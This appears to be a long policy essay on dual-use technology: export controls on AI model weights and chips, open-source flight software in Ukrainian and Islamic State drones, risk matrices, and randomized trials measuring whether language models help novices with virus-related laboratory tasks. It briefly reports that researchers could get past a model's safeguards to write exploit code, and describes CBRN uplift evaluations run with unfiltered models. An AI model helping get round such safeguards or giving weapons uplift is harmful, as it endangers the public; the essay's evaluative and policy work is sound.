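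The FinFisher case is weak evidence that software is too easy to copy to control. According to the published account, nobody had to leak the spyware. A company with an office, managers and a bank account supplied it without permission, much as an arms dealer might supply weapons. Spyware also stops working as phone makers fix the flaws it depends on, so buyers need regular updates from the seller, which gives officials more than one chance to cut them off. Copied encryption programs and model weights, however, keep working without such updates.

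### The weights of advanced models

Wassenaar's lists did not cover AI when Riebe and colleagues wrote. In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the US acted alone. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses dual-use exports, placed new controls on advanced chips and on model weights in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Steptoe, describes the control on weights as the first of its kind.

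The bureau chose to control weights because they are the scarce part of a model. Other developers can often read about a model's design or work it out, but to produce new weights they need a huge number of chips and a long training run. The bureau acknowledged that stolen weights "can be copied and sent anywhere in the world instantaneously", so it aimed to keep the original file out of places where someone might steal it. Exporters would need a licence for every destination, and in riskier places the recipient would have to meet security conditions for storing the weights. The rule made exceptions for companies based in 18 allied countries and territories, such as Japan and Germany. It added no restrictions on customers who used a model over the internet, since they receive answers and not the file.

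The control covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The bureau treated the amount of computing as a reasonable proxy for ability. Like key length, it is a number that a developer can report and an official can compare with a limit. Fixed limits on both also become outdated. As developers learn to get more ability out of the same amount of computing, increasingly capable models fall below the computing limit.

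Open-weight models were exempt, which the bureau described as consistent with its general practice. A developer with a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations would have needed a licence to send the weights to a customer in Brazil, but not to publish them. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that the control also did not apply to closed models trained with fewer operations than the most advanced open-weight model. If somebody had published the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the developer would no longer have needed a licence to send its closed model to Brazil.

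This is another form of the mass-market exemption for encryption, and it follows the logic of marginal risk, since guarding a file achieves little when an equally capable one is free. But the rule compared models by computing rather than ability, so a large, badly trained open model could have exempted a smaller and much better closed one. Any developer able to publish a large enough model could also have raised the threshold without the bureau's consent.

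Nobody found out how well this would have worked, because on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) now argued that its own rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, but Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* reported that officials had orders not to enforce it. Industry's earlier objections, quoted in FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*, were mostly about chips. Ned Finkle of the chipmaker Nvidia, for instance, complained that the rule would control technology already found in gaming PCs. The withdrawal is therefore poor evidence on whether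 weights can be controlled.

### A letter about two models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department tried a more direct method. Its secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent the AI company Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access its Mythos and Fable models. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), an article by the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that the requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the US. According to press reports, another American company had warned officials that researchers could get past the models' safeguards and use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

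Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June the department allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos, and on 30 June it lifted the licence requirement for both models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that, according to Lutnick, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on release standards, and report malicious activity. The models were still not equally available in July, when National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* described Mythos as limited to approved American institutions.

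The letter was technically effective because the developer held the only copies and could stop all use, which no government could have done with PGP. It was aimed at foreign intelligence services but also cut off American hospitals and programmers. It had no effect on models whose weights were already public. The National Law Review contrasts the American models with Chinese ones that users can download and run anywhere.

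The legal basis was weaker. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the bureau had said that using software remotely is not an export, because the user receives no software or technology. The letter still treated access as an export. Congress was considering a bill to let the bureau regulate remote access, which would probably be unnecessary if the bureau already had that power. One customer with employees in Canada went to court, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers.

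### From weights back to hardware

The US government withdrew an early draft rule on chip exports in March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. The draft would have required foreign operators of the largest computing clusters to invest in American ones. An interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 formally rescinded and replaced the 2025 framework, and removed its control on model weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) sets out.

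Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that it knows will rent more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, the bureau's measure of a chip's power, added up over all the chips involved. That is about 2,500 chips rated at 4,800, one of the cut-offs in the bureau's chip controls, or fewer if the chips are faster. If a data centre will not provide enough information about its customers, the law presumes that the exporter knew.

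Controlling chips is attractive because they are objects, which puts them at the more governable end of Tucker's scale, and because training or running a large model takes a great many of them. The bureau had already found Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries, so this control can be evaded too, but smugglers have to move every chip rather than copy a file once. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) casts doubt on whether the bureau has the authority for all of the new rule, because the rule again covers remote access and the bill in Congress has not become law.

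The chip rule does not help with models that already exist. It may slow the training of new models and make it more expensive to run a large model for many users. But a group running a modest downloaded model on a few computers would be far below the limit.

### Delay, cost and liability

A control can be worth having even if copies eventually escape. The bureau argued in 2025 that slower diffusion would give people time to understand the risks of each generation of models and prepare protections before the weights spread around the world. Suppose misuse of a tool would cost its victims £1 million a month. A control that holds for six months saves them £6 million, and more if they use the time to fix their weaknesses. If nobody uses the time, the losses are only postponed, though that is still better than having them sooner.

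Controls also make misuse harder. A buyer who can't buy openly may have to go through intermediaries, do without updates and support, or rely on a stolen copy that somebody has tampered with. These obstacles matter little to a well-funded intelligence service but may deter a small group.

The strongest argument for export controls is probably that they create liability. They give prosecutors an offence to charge, as with FinFisher, and give a company's lawyers a reason to turn down a doubtful customer. Liability deters people who have something to lose, but an anonymous volunteer who posts altered model weights is much harder to find than a spyware company. By the time anyone finds the volunteer, the file may be on thousands of machines.

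Lawful users bear much of the burden of these controls. Foreign customers put up with weak encryption for years, and Fable's users lost the model for almost three weeks. Whether that was justified depends on how much harm the controls prevented, which nobody measured in either case.

The three cases also do not provide a success rate. They are famous because people fought over them, while an official's quiet refusal to license a dangerous buyer gets no such attention. All three are American or European. The US never enforced the control on model weights, so that case is more useful as policy history than as evidence of whether controls work. In the other two, technology, commerce and politics all changed at the same time, and there was no similar country without controls for comparison. The safest reading is that governments have found it hard to maintain controls once equivalent software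 was on general sale or free to download. There is a stronger case for controls on identifiable sellers.

### Looking for spillover in patents and careers

Measuring how much technology passes between civilian and military users would be more systematic than relying on well-known disputes. Schmid, Riebe and Reuter (2022) tried this with patents in *Dual-Use and Trustworthy?*. A patent normally cites relevant earlier inventions, so citations can show knowledge moving from one field to another. If arms makers were building on civilian AI, some weapons patents should cite AI patents.

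The team collected 5,365 patents from EU countries, published between January 2008 and June 2018 and classified under AI or under weapons and ammunition. Only 724 of them cited other patents, for a total of 2,438 citations. None of these citations linked the two fields. Weapons patents mostly cited other weapons patents, and the largest group of citations from AI patents, 14.6 per cent, went to other AI patents.

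Schmid and colleagues then sorted German patents by company, since a defence company can file a patent that isn't classed as a weapon. They again found almost no exchange. Among the AI patents, the only citation between two defence companies was by Airbus, of Lockheed Martin, and in three other pairs a civilian applicant cited a defence company. Rheinmetall, a German arms manufacturer, cited its own patents 231 times. The same research group also studied career histories from LinkedIn and found little spillover between defence and civilian work.

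These results count against the common claim that AI passes easily from civilian companies to the arms industry, at least for patented inventions in Europe up to 2018. They are useful because people often make that claim without data. Schmid and colleagues acknowledge that their data exclude secret patents and trade secrets, and that they left out advanced robotics and aerospace. The AI category was narrow, so a weapon that recognises targets in camera images could have been filed under another category. With only 724 citing patents, the study could also have missed a modest flow of AI to the arms industry.

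A larger problem is that copying leaves no trace in patent or career data. An engineer at an arms company can download an open-source program for recognising vehicles, adapt it over a weekend and load it onto a drone, all without filing a patent or changing jobs. The National Law Review reports that Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models have passed one billion downloads and are the basis of roughly 40 per cent of new derivative models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Patent and career data would not show how many of those copies, if any, ended up in a weapon.

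## Open-source software in drones and robots

Footage of attacks and captured documents can sometimes show whether a weapon runs on open-source software, which patents cannot. Most of this evidence concerns drones. Righetti and Boulanin list several cases in which soldiers or armed groups adopted robotics software written for civilians, but caution that military use is not necessarily misuse. The developers of a hobbyist program did not intend for an army to defend its country with it, but some of them may approve.

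### Betaflight in Ukraine's attack drones

A quadcopter stays level only if its motors change speed many times a second, which no pilot could do by hand, so a small circuit board called the flight controller does it. The program on the board reads the motion sensors, compares the drone's movement with the pilot's commands and adjusts the motors. Betaflight is a free, open-source flight control program that hobbyists use on first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by live video. Righetti and Boulanin, citing a press report from February 2024, write that Ukrainian manufacturers now use it widely in drones that explode on impact.

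The drones need a program like Betaflight to fly, but they also need motors, so it is more useful to ask what the manufacturers would have done if Betaflight had not existed. They would probably have used something similar. The Linux Foundation's directory page *Drone & Flight Controller Firmware* lists ten open-source projects for drones and other remote-controlled vehicles, with 28,235 contributors and an estimated value of $889 million.

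The manufacturers' complaints are mostly about parts. According to Militarnyi's *In Ukraine flight controllers for drones have been developed*, Chinese suppliers had limited exports to Ukraine, and a charitable fund called Wild Hornets began making its own flight controller boards. As production grew, the cost of one of its drones fell from $400 to $350. Tollast's *Drones* (2025), a paper for the Royal United Services Institute in London, lists flight controllers, motors and sensors as components that commonly come from China. According to Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian research group, the industry installs Ukrainian software on its flight controllers and delivers hundreds of thousands of systems a month, but still depends on foreign materials for its batteries and motors. Free software saved these manufacturers development costs, and cheap parts let them build drones in such numbers.

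### ArduPilot in the strikes of June 2025

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked airfields deep inside Russia with small drones that it had smuggled nearby in lorries. The drones ran ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot that began as a hobby project almost 20 years ago and can follow a planned route without a pilot's help.

CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis in Washington, considers the use of ArduPilot confirmed by images released on the day of the attack. 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software* quotes Chris Anderson, one of the project's creators, who commented under footage of the attack that it showed ArduPilot, "launched from my basement 18 years ago". The use of ArduPilot seems well established, but its exact role is less certain because the lorries self-destructed afterwards and outsiders have had to rely largely on what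 Ukraine chose to publish.

The fullest account of that role is *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). The pilots flew the drones from outside Russia over Russian mobile phone networks, so their commands arrived late. ArduPilot kept each drone level and on course in the meantime. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) adds that the drones could stay on their paths when a pilot briefly lost the signal. Reports suggest that image-recognition software helped with aiming, but neither CSIS nor CEPA found direct evidence.

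The 117 drones that Ukraine launched cost at most $117,000, based on CSIS's estimate of $600 to $1,000 each. The rest of the operation was much harder to copy. It took 18 months of planning, a smuggling route, and Russian lorry drivers who did not know what they were carrying. Ukraine says it damaged or destroyed 41 aircraft, or roughly one for every three drones, while CEPA cites open-source estimates of at least 22, or roughly one for every five. *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), by the defence intelligence company Janes, reports that the attack on a fifth airfield failed because the munitions exploded on the way there, which no autopilot could have prevented.

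CEPA credits the operation's success to planning, creativity and deception more than to advanced hardware. A state agency with 18 months to prepare could have adapted another autopilot or paid programmers to write one, so ArduPilot probably saved it time and little else. A small group with no programmers would gain more from ArduPilot. Chatham House warns that versions of all the technologies used in the operation are available to such groups, but they would still have to get the drones to the target.

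### A military branch of the Robot Operating System

The Robot Operating System (ROS) is a collection of open-source tools that gives the parts of a robot a common way to exchange messages. A laboratory can use it to connect its own steering program to another laboratory's camera program. Righetti and Boulanin report that ROS now supports the development of military robots through a branch called ROS-M.

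Cheap hardware is probably less important here, because an army can afford expensive vehicles. ROS mainly saves the army's engineers from rewriting the same basic software. ROS-M is also openly military, so anyone who objects to it is objecting to what armies do, not to a hidden diversion of civilian work. Righetti and Boulanin do not describe a particular robot built with ROS-M or what that robot did, so the case is evidence that armies have adopted the software, but not that the software has caused harm.

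### Islamic State's drones

Righetti and Boulanin's clearest example of misuse is that of Islamic State, which they say used commercial drones and open-source software "like QGround". They presumably mean QGroundControl, a program that lets an operator draw a route on a map, send it to a drone's autopilot and follow the flight.

The evidence is much better for the drones than for the software. The Combating Terrorism Center (2017), at the US military academy at West Point, analysed 21 of the group's documents, which a researcher had obtained in Mosul. Seventeen were equipment lists, purchase requests or receipts. The Center mentions items such as cameras, GPS units and a long-range radio link, but no ground-control program. Two documents were reports on training flights, written on a form with a space for the coordinates of points along the route. The form doesn't show whether operators planned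 these routes with a program like QGroundControl, though they might well have.

Rassler (2018), in *The Islamic State and Drones*, attributes the Islamic State's success with drones to simplicity, supply and scale. Its members bought ordinary quadcopters and related parts through at least 16 companies in seven or more countries, then added a simple device for dropping small bombs. In October 2016, a bomb hidden in one of the group's drones killed two Kurdish soldiers. By the following spring, the group was carrying out 60 to more than 100 drone bombings a month.

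In September 2017 there were only seven reported sightings of the group's drones. Sightings and bombings are different measures, but that difference cannot explain such a large fall. Open-source software was no harder to obtain than it had been in the spring, so it was evidently not what limited the number of attacks. But the group had lost Mosul, and Rassler observes that its power was declining in other ways too.

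A shop-bought quadcopter also comes with its manufacturer's own flight software. Open-source programs are more likely to have mattered for the fixed-wing drones that the group built or modified itself. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, says the group's early drone work relied heavily on improvisation and battlefield experience.

Other armed groups have taken up drones since. In *Still Aiming at the Harder Targets*, Haugstvedt (2024) found 1,122 attacks by violent non-state groups using armed drones, in countries from Mexico to Myanmar. He relied on publicly available sources, so unreported attacks are missing. The count can't show how many of the drones ran open-source software, or how many attacks would have happened without it.

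### Two robots in a risk matrix

Righetti and Boulanin published their method in January 2026 for developers who have to judge such risks before releasing anything. The table applies their factors to the two examples they compare, flight-control software and an open-source surgical robot. They do not score either example, so the table's entries and scores are illustrative.

| Factor | Flight-control software | Open-source surgical robot |
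|---|---|---|
| Maturity | Hobbyists have used and tested it for years | A research design that somebody still has to build |
| Form of dissemination | A documented package, ready to install | Plans and code written for specialists |
| Skill and resources needed | A hobbyist's skill and a few hundred dollars | Engineering skill, costly equipment and a patient |
| Who or what is harmed | People, vehicles and buildings | A patient |
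| Reach in time and space | Repeated attacks over a wide area | One event in one room |
| Directness | Direct if the drone is armed, indirect if it finds targets for others | Direct |
| Likelihood (1 to 3) | 3 | 1 |
| Severity (1 to 3) | 2 or 3 | 1 or 3 |
| Likelihood × severity | 6 or 9 | 1 or 3 |

The likelihood scores are fairly easy to defend. Armed groups already use drones, whereas someone with access to a patient in surgery has easier ways to hurt them than reprogramming a robot. But likelihood can rise as the technology changes. Righetti and Boulanin expect general-purpose AI models that can control many kinds of robot to become more "misuse-ready", because adapting them takes less engineering.

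Severity is harder to score. The surgical robot gets a 3 if the assessor considers how badly the victim could be hurt, but a 1 if the assessor counts victims. The flight software might get a 2 for a single attack and a 3 for years of attacks. The assessor also has to decide which attacks are realistic. ICCT's *A Comparative Study of Non-State Violent Drone use in the Middle East*, which covers five armed groups, found no evidence that any non-state group had seriously tried to deliver weapons of mass destruction by drone. It recommends concentrating on what groups have actually done, which is a reason not to give the flight software a 3 because of an imagined chemical attack.

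Deciding what counts as harm is also difficult. The matrix has no separate category for a bomber destroyed in a war of self-defence, which a Ukrainian assessor might record as a benefit and a Russian assessor as a severe loss. If Righetti and Boulanin are right that military use is not automatically misuse, assessors should state which military uses they counted as harmful.

Flight software scores higher than the surgical robot on every combination in the table, so the matrix supports Righetti and Boulanin's view that flight software is the riskier of the two. The matrix is less helpful for deciding on safeguards, because a score of 3 is medium in the published grid but low in its key. If the surgical robot scores 3, its developers could cite that score to justify adding safeguards or adding none.

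### Cox's criticism of risk matrices

Righetti and Boulanin could easily correct the label, but some faults of risk matrices are harder to fix. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), by the American risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox, explains that a matrix puts very different risks in the same cell and can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Cox calculated that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10 per cent of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

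Suppose a likelihood below one third counts as low, one between one and two thirds as medium, and anything above that as high. Harm to fewer than 100 people is low, harm to between 100 and 200 is medium, and harm to between 200 and 300 is high. A misuse with a 35 per cent chance of hurting 110 people is medium on both scales and scores 4. Another, with a 30 per cent chance of hurting 290 people, is low for likelihood and high for harm, so it scores 3. The matrix gives the second misuse the lower score, even though the expected number of people hurt is 87 for the second and 38.5 for the first.

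This happens most easily when likely events are mild and severe ones are rare. Cox warned that a risk matrix can then lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Misuse of robots may well follow that pattern, since crashing a drone into a fence takes much less effort than organising an attack on a crowd.

The usual defence of a matrix is that it gives people something definite to argue about, and that nobody should treat the score as a measurement. *The Ethical Assessment of Autonomous Systems in Practice* (2021), from two schools at the University of St. Gallen, makes a similar case for another rating tool. Assessors first rate how autonomous a robot is, then rate the relevance of each of 29 criteria (37 if a primary function of the robot is to cause harm) as low, medium or high. The St. Gallen researchers tried the tool on four robots in 2020, including the four-legged ANYmal. They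 do not claim that it gives straightforward answers, and suggest that discussing the risks may be one of the most important steps.

That defence of a matrix works in a meeting, where somebody can object that the misuse with a score of 3 would hurt more people, but it fails once an institution attaches rules to the labels. Righetti and Boulanin propose that professional bodies sort robotics work into low, medium, high and unacceptable risk, partly on the model of biosafety levels, and use the category to decide how much screening and restriction the work needs. An error in the rating would then determine what a laboratory may publish. Assessors could reduce the problem by writing the numbers they have in mind, however rough, next to each score.

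### Safeguards in code that anyone can edit

If the risk is unacceptable, Righetti and Boulanin recommend measures short of secrecy, including geofencing, restrictive licences, reduced functions and controlled access. Some of these measures are much less effective than others once people can edit the source code.

Geofencing is the weakest of them. The program compares the drone's position with a map of forbidden areas and keeps the drone out of them, so anyone who has the source code and knows how to rebuild the program can delete the check. Geofencing is not secure even when the code is closed. International Business Times reported that the manufacturer DJI added parts of Iraq and Syria to its no-fly zones in late February 2017. Rassler repeats a report that Islamic State evaded a no-fly zone over Mosul by altering the drones' software or blocking their satellite signal, though he is not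 sure that this worked. Geofencing didn't stop the group's bombing campaign, which peaked that spring, but we don't know how many more flights there would have been without it.

Righetti and Boulanin suggest licences that forbid certain uses, which would still apply after someone edits the code and would let developers sue violators or refuse them updates. Like export controls, such licences deter only people with something to lose, and would not have deterred Islamic State. A project that adopted one would also no longer be open-source in the strict sense, because the standard definition rules out licences that prohibit particular uses. Hardware sellers have a similar problem. The drone maker iFlight (2023) says it opposes combat use and does not sell to countries at war. It later said that it had told distributors not to supply customers in conflict zones, but that it could not influence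 how people use its products after they leave its control.

Leaving out a dangerous function is a longer-lasting safeguard than locking it, because a misuser has to write the missing code instead of deleting a line. How much longer it lasts depends on how hard the code is to write and whether another project already offers the function. This approach suits a navigation program that doesn't need to follow moving people, but it works poorly for flight-control software, where there is little to remove. For example, ArduPilot's ability to keep flying steadily through a lost signal helped in the attack on the airfields, but it also prevents a farmer's drone from crashing.

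Controlled access works only as long as no approved user passes on a copy and there is no good substitute. The closure of BLHeli_32 in 2024 in effect tested the second condition. BLHeli_32 was closed-source software for the boards that drive a drone's motors, and most first-person-view (FPV) drones used software from the BLHeli family. Its Norwegian maker closed the business, citing illegal use by sanctioned countries such as Russia for warfare. Hackaday's *The End Of BLHeli_32* (2024) reported that an open-source program, AM32, could largely replace it and that copies of BLHeli_32 were still online. The closure may have protected the company from prosecution under sanctions law, but it probably did little to ground Russian drones.

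Righetti and Boulanin also mention anti-tamper mechanisms, such as a circuit board that runs only software its manufacturer has approved. A misuser who edits the source code can't run the edited program on such a board, but can still buy an unlocked one, so the protection depends on who sells which hardware. Hardware can at least be traced to its seller in a way that a download can't. Investigators traced some of Islamic State's drones to the companies that had sold them, and Rassler recommends more of that work.

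### What developers of self-driving cars had considered

All of these measures require developers to recognise a risk first. In 2020 PEASEC, a research group in Darmstadt, interviewed 25 developers, researchers and others involved with autonomous driving in Germany. Sebastian Schwartz, Laura Guntrum and Christian Reuter published the results in two papers in 2022.

Most of the interviewees knew about the general debate on dual use, but few had thought hard about military uses of their own work. Schwartz and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that each engineer works on a small part of a vehicle so complex that it is easy to feel no responsibility for how people use it. The second is that the engineers hardly ever discussed misuse with each other, and there were no standard guidelines to prompt them.

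When asked, however, 24 interviewees named at least one technology that might pass from self-driving cars to the military. They thought sensors and the software that interprets a vehicle's surroundings would transfer most easily, since weapons also have to locate and identify objects. Some expected civilian spending to make such sensors cheaper for armies.

Twenty-five interviews in one country cannot establish how common these attitudes are, and the attitudes may have changed since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which came after the interviews. The questions may also have prompted interviewees to find a military use. Even so, when asked, they could name uses they had not considered before, which suggests that many engineers lack an occasion to think about misuse more than the ability.

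That supports the least demanding parts of Righetti and Boulanin's roadmap for robotics. They want universities to teach dual-use risk within core engineering courses, and funders, journals and professional bodies to ask for risk assessments and reward good ones. The more demanding parts are screening papers before publication and requiring people to identify themselves and state their purpose before downloading high-risk code.

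They also propose a systematic record of actual misuse, listing which technology people used, where and for what. Such a record could help settle, for example, whether Islamic State really relied on open-source ground-control software. They also want roboticists to agree on which uses are off limits. Several companies, including Boston Dynamics, have already called for rules against arming general-purpose robots. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 but still disagree about what to forbid.

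In *To what extent is this ecosystem used in military cases?*, a discussion on ArduPilot's forum, one of the project's developers explains that the team voted some years ago not to involve the project or its core developers in weaponised systems, and points to its code of conduct. The code of conduct can guide what the developers work on, but it could not prevent Ukraine's security service from using a copy of the software.

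## Trials that measure what a model adds, and the step from there to risk

The drone attacks are cases of observed use, in which people took software written for one purpose and used it for another. When the possible harm is a home-made virus, assessors would rather not wait for such cases, so they look for evidence at two earlier stages, plausibility and performance. A harmful use is plausible if assessors have good reason to think a model could help with it, such as high scores on written questions. Evidence of performance goes further by showing that people with the model do better at a measured task than people without it.

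Evidence at one stage does not show what will happen at the next. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. That score made it plausible that a beginner could learn laboratory work from a model, but the beginner would still have to do the work by hand.

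### How an uplift trial works

Uplift trials collect evidence of performance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that some researchers use "uplift" for any improvement in what people can do with AI, while others mean only an improvement that may create risk. It recommends describing the trial's design instead of using the term, by naming the AI system, the outcome, the participants and the alternative they had.

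The organisers of these trials recruit people who resemble the misuser they are worried about, usually novices, and assign them at random to two groups. One group can use the model and the internet, and the other can use only the internet. If people chose their own group, the keenest might all pick the model, and nobody could separate the effect of their keenness from that of the model. The comparison group needs the internet because a misuser without a model would still have search engines and videos. The difference between the groups' results therefore estimates what the model adds, which is what matters for marginal risk.

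Organisers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they set a proxy task, which needs similar skills but produces something harmless. Before the trial, they register a primary outcome, the main result they will use to judge the model's effect. Otherwise they could measure many things and report whichever looked best. With five independent outcomes and the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance, the chance that at least one passes by luck is 23 per cent. Ideally, the people who score the work don't know which group it came from.

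### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The non-profit Active Site ran it in a Massachusetts laboratory between June and August 2025. The 153 participants had almost no laboratory experience, though half were from biological subjects. Each worked alone in up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Seventy-seven participants could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and the other 76 had only the internet. All participants had four hours of training in using language models beforehand.

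The participants attempted five tasks that stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials but no instructions. The primary outcome was completing the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 per cent) completed all three, as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the success rates is 0.79 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). If the models made no difference, a result at least this favourable to them would occur about three times in four.

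The models looked more useful on parts of the work. The group with models had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences reached significance. Cell culture came closest, at 68.8 per cent against 55.3. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the cell culture gap was significant, at 79.7 per cent against 62.5. That comparison is weaker evidence because people partly decided for themselves whether to keep coming, so the groups were no longer determined by chance alone. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

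Because so few people finished, the team pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that it chose after the trial. The team estimated that access to AI models multiplies a novice's success rate on a typical task of this type by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This interval is for a single further task that nobody in the trial attempted. The earlier interval, for completing all three core tasks, also ends at 2.62 by coincidence.

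The participants' records suggest why the models did not help more. For the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a novice would find these errors hard to notice. Forty per cent of the people with models never uploaded a picture to one. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows the hand movements a task requires. Those who used the models most did no better at cell culture than the rest.

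### Why the result shows neither safety nor danger

A trial that finds no significant difference can still have missed a real one. Hong and colleagues planned their trial for success rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them. At the success rate they observed without models, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The difference in percentage points is more informative than the ratio. A rough 95 per cent interval for the difference, calculated here from the same counts, runs from about 10 points worse with the models to about 7 points better. The trial is therefore decent evidence against the 21.6-point gain the team had planned for, at least for these novices over eight weeks. But even a 7-point gain could matter a great deal if millions of people had access to the model.

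The figure of 1.42 is not evidence of danger either, because its interval includes no effect and even a small reduction, and the team chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished. The trial also left out much of what a real attacker would have to do, such as finding a laboratory, buying materials and combining the tasks into one project. But an attacker might also work for longer than the trial's eight weeks, get help from other people or be much better at using the models. In reflections published by METR, one of the trial's organisers says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the effect in real conditions, and stresses that this one covered only one type of misuser, the novice. Trials with teams of experts would be harder to run, because expert teams are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define.

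### A pilot with ten people

The other laboratory study is much smaller. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no experience of laboratory biology. All ten could use the internet, and five also had ChatGPT o1. Both groups had about three days to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin.

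Three people with ChatGPT and one without completed the work on their first attempt. If ChatGPT made no difference, random assignment would still put at least three of those four successes in the ChatGPT group about one time in four. After a second attempt, the totals were four with ChatGPT and three without, and a chemical analysis confirmed the product for three people with ChatGPT and two without. Experts also helped volunteers who were stuck, which probably hid some of the difference between the groups.

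Romero-Severson and colleagues present the study as a pilot and argue that statistical tests are the wrong goal for research like this, because people and conditions vary too much. They would rather record in detail how people use the model and where it misleads them. Their observations partly support this. In early sessions, volunteers using a version of ChatGPT with video and voice repeatedly got instructions to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. The problem seemed to go away with o1. Details like this could help a developer improve a safeguard or a product, but a regulator who wants to know whether a model adds 2 points or 20 still needs larger groups.

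Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend a task so hard that almost nobody in the comparison group can finish it, so that there is room for improvement. Hong's core sequence met that condition, but almost nobody with a model could finish it either, which left nine successes to compare. A task with several scored steps partly avoids this problem.

Neither laboratory used models from 2026, and nobody seems to have published a comparable trial of novices that did.

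### Attack plans on paper

In a cheaper kind of trial, people write a plan and experts mark it. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviews the early exercises of this type. One from 2023 led to the claim that models would make dangerous agents widely accessible, but it had no comparison group. RAND, with 45 participants, and OpenAI, with 100, compared models with the internet alone and found no statistically significant gain. Peppin and colleagues concluded that the language models of the time posed no immediate risk. They also objected that a plan covers only an early part of the chain from intention to harm, and asked researchers to study the whole chain. Their conclusion about risk is two years old and concerns much weaker models, but their objection still applies to any study of plans.

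In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) try to make such exercises comparable by setting the standards in advance. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Under the framework, a developer first decides who counts as a non-expert, then which attacks and which stages of those attacks the study covers, and then how large an improvement counts as "material uplift".

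An improvement counts only if it is statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons and equals at least a tenth of the experts' marking scale. It must also appear both when people write a plan with the model from the start and when they use the model to revise a plan they wrote without it. Three further criteria set thresholds for expert-level instruction, practical guidance and the plan's chance of success. The developer concludes that the model provides uplift overall only if it meets all of these criteria.

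The team tried this on an unreleased model with 527 non-experts. Experts marked the plans without knowing which ones were model-assisted. Only the radiological plans showed material uplift, yet the experts judged the instruction to be at expert level in 68 per cent of the model-assisted radiological plans and 69 per cent of the chemical ones. A developer who had looked only at the quality of the model's instruction would have treated the two areas alike.

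The strict rule guards against false alarms, but it could miss a real effect. A model that greatly helped people write new plans but did nothing for existing ones would not meet it. In safety decisions, missing a real effect may be the worse mistake, so developers should also look at results that meet only part of the rule. In the chemical area, for example, the model improved the practical side of existing plans but not the science.

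Gupta and colleagues balanced the groups for experience with language models, but the main text does not mention random assignment. Most of the team worked at Amazon, which did not name the model it tested, so outsiders cannot easily check the result. The team also emphasises that nobody carried out any of the plans. The experts could only forecast each plan's chance of success, so the study provides weaker evidence of performance than a laboratory trial.

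### From a trial result to a risk estimate

A developer could learn from such a trial that its model crosses a threshold, but not how many deaths to expect. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) offers a way to use the trial result to estimate deaths. Luca Righetti, a senior author on the Hong trial, wrote the report for the research organisation GovAI. He is not the roboticist who wrote with Boulanin. The report covers only individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to cause an epidemic. It excludes states, as well as agents such as anthrax.

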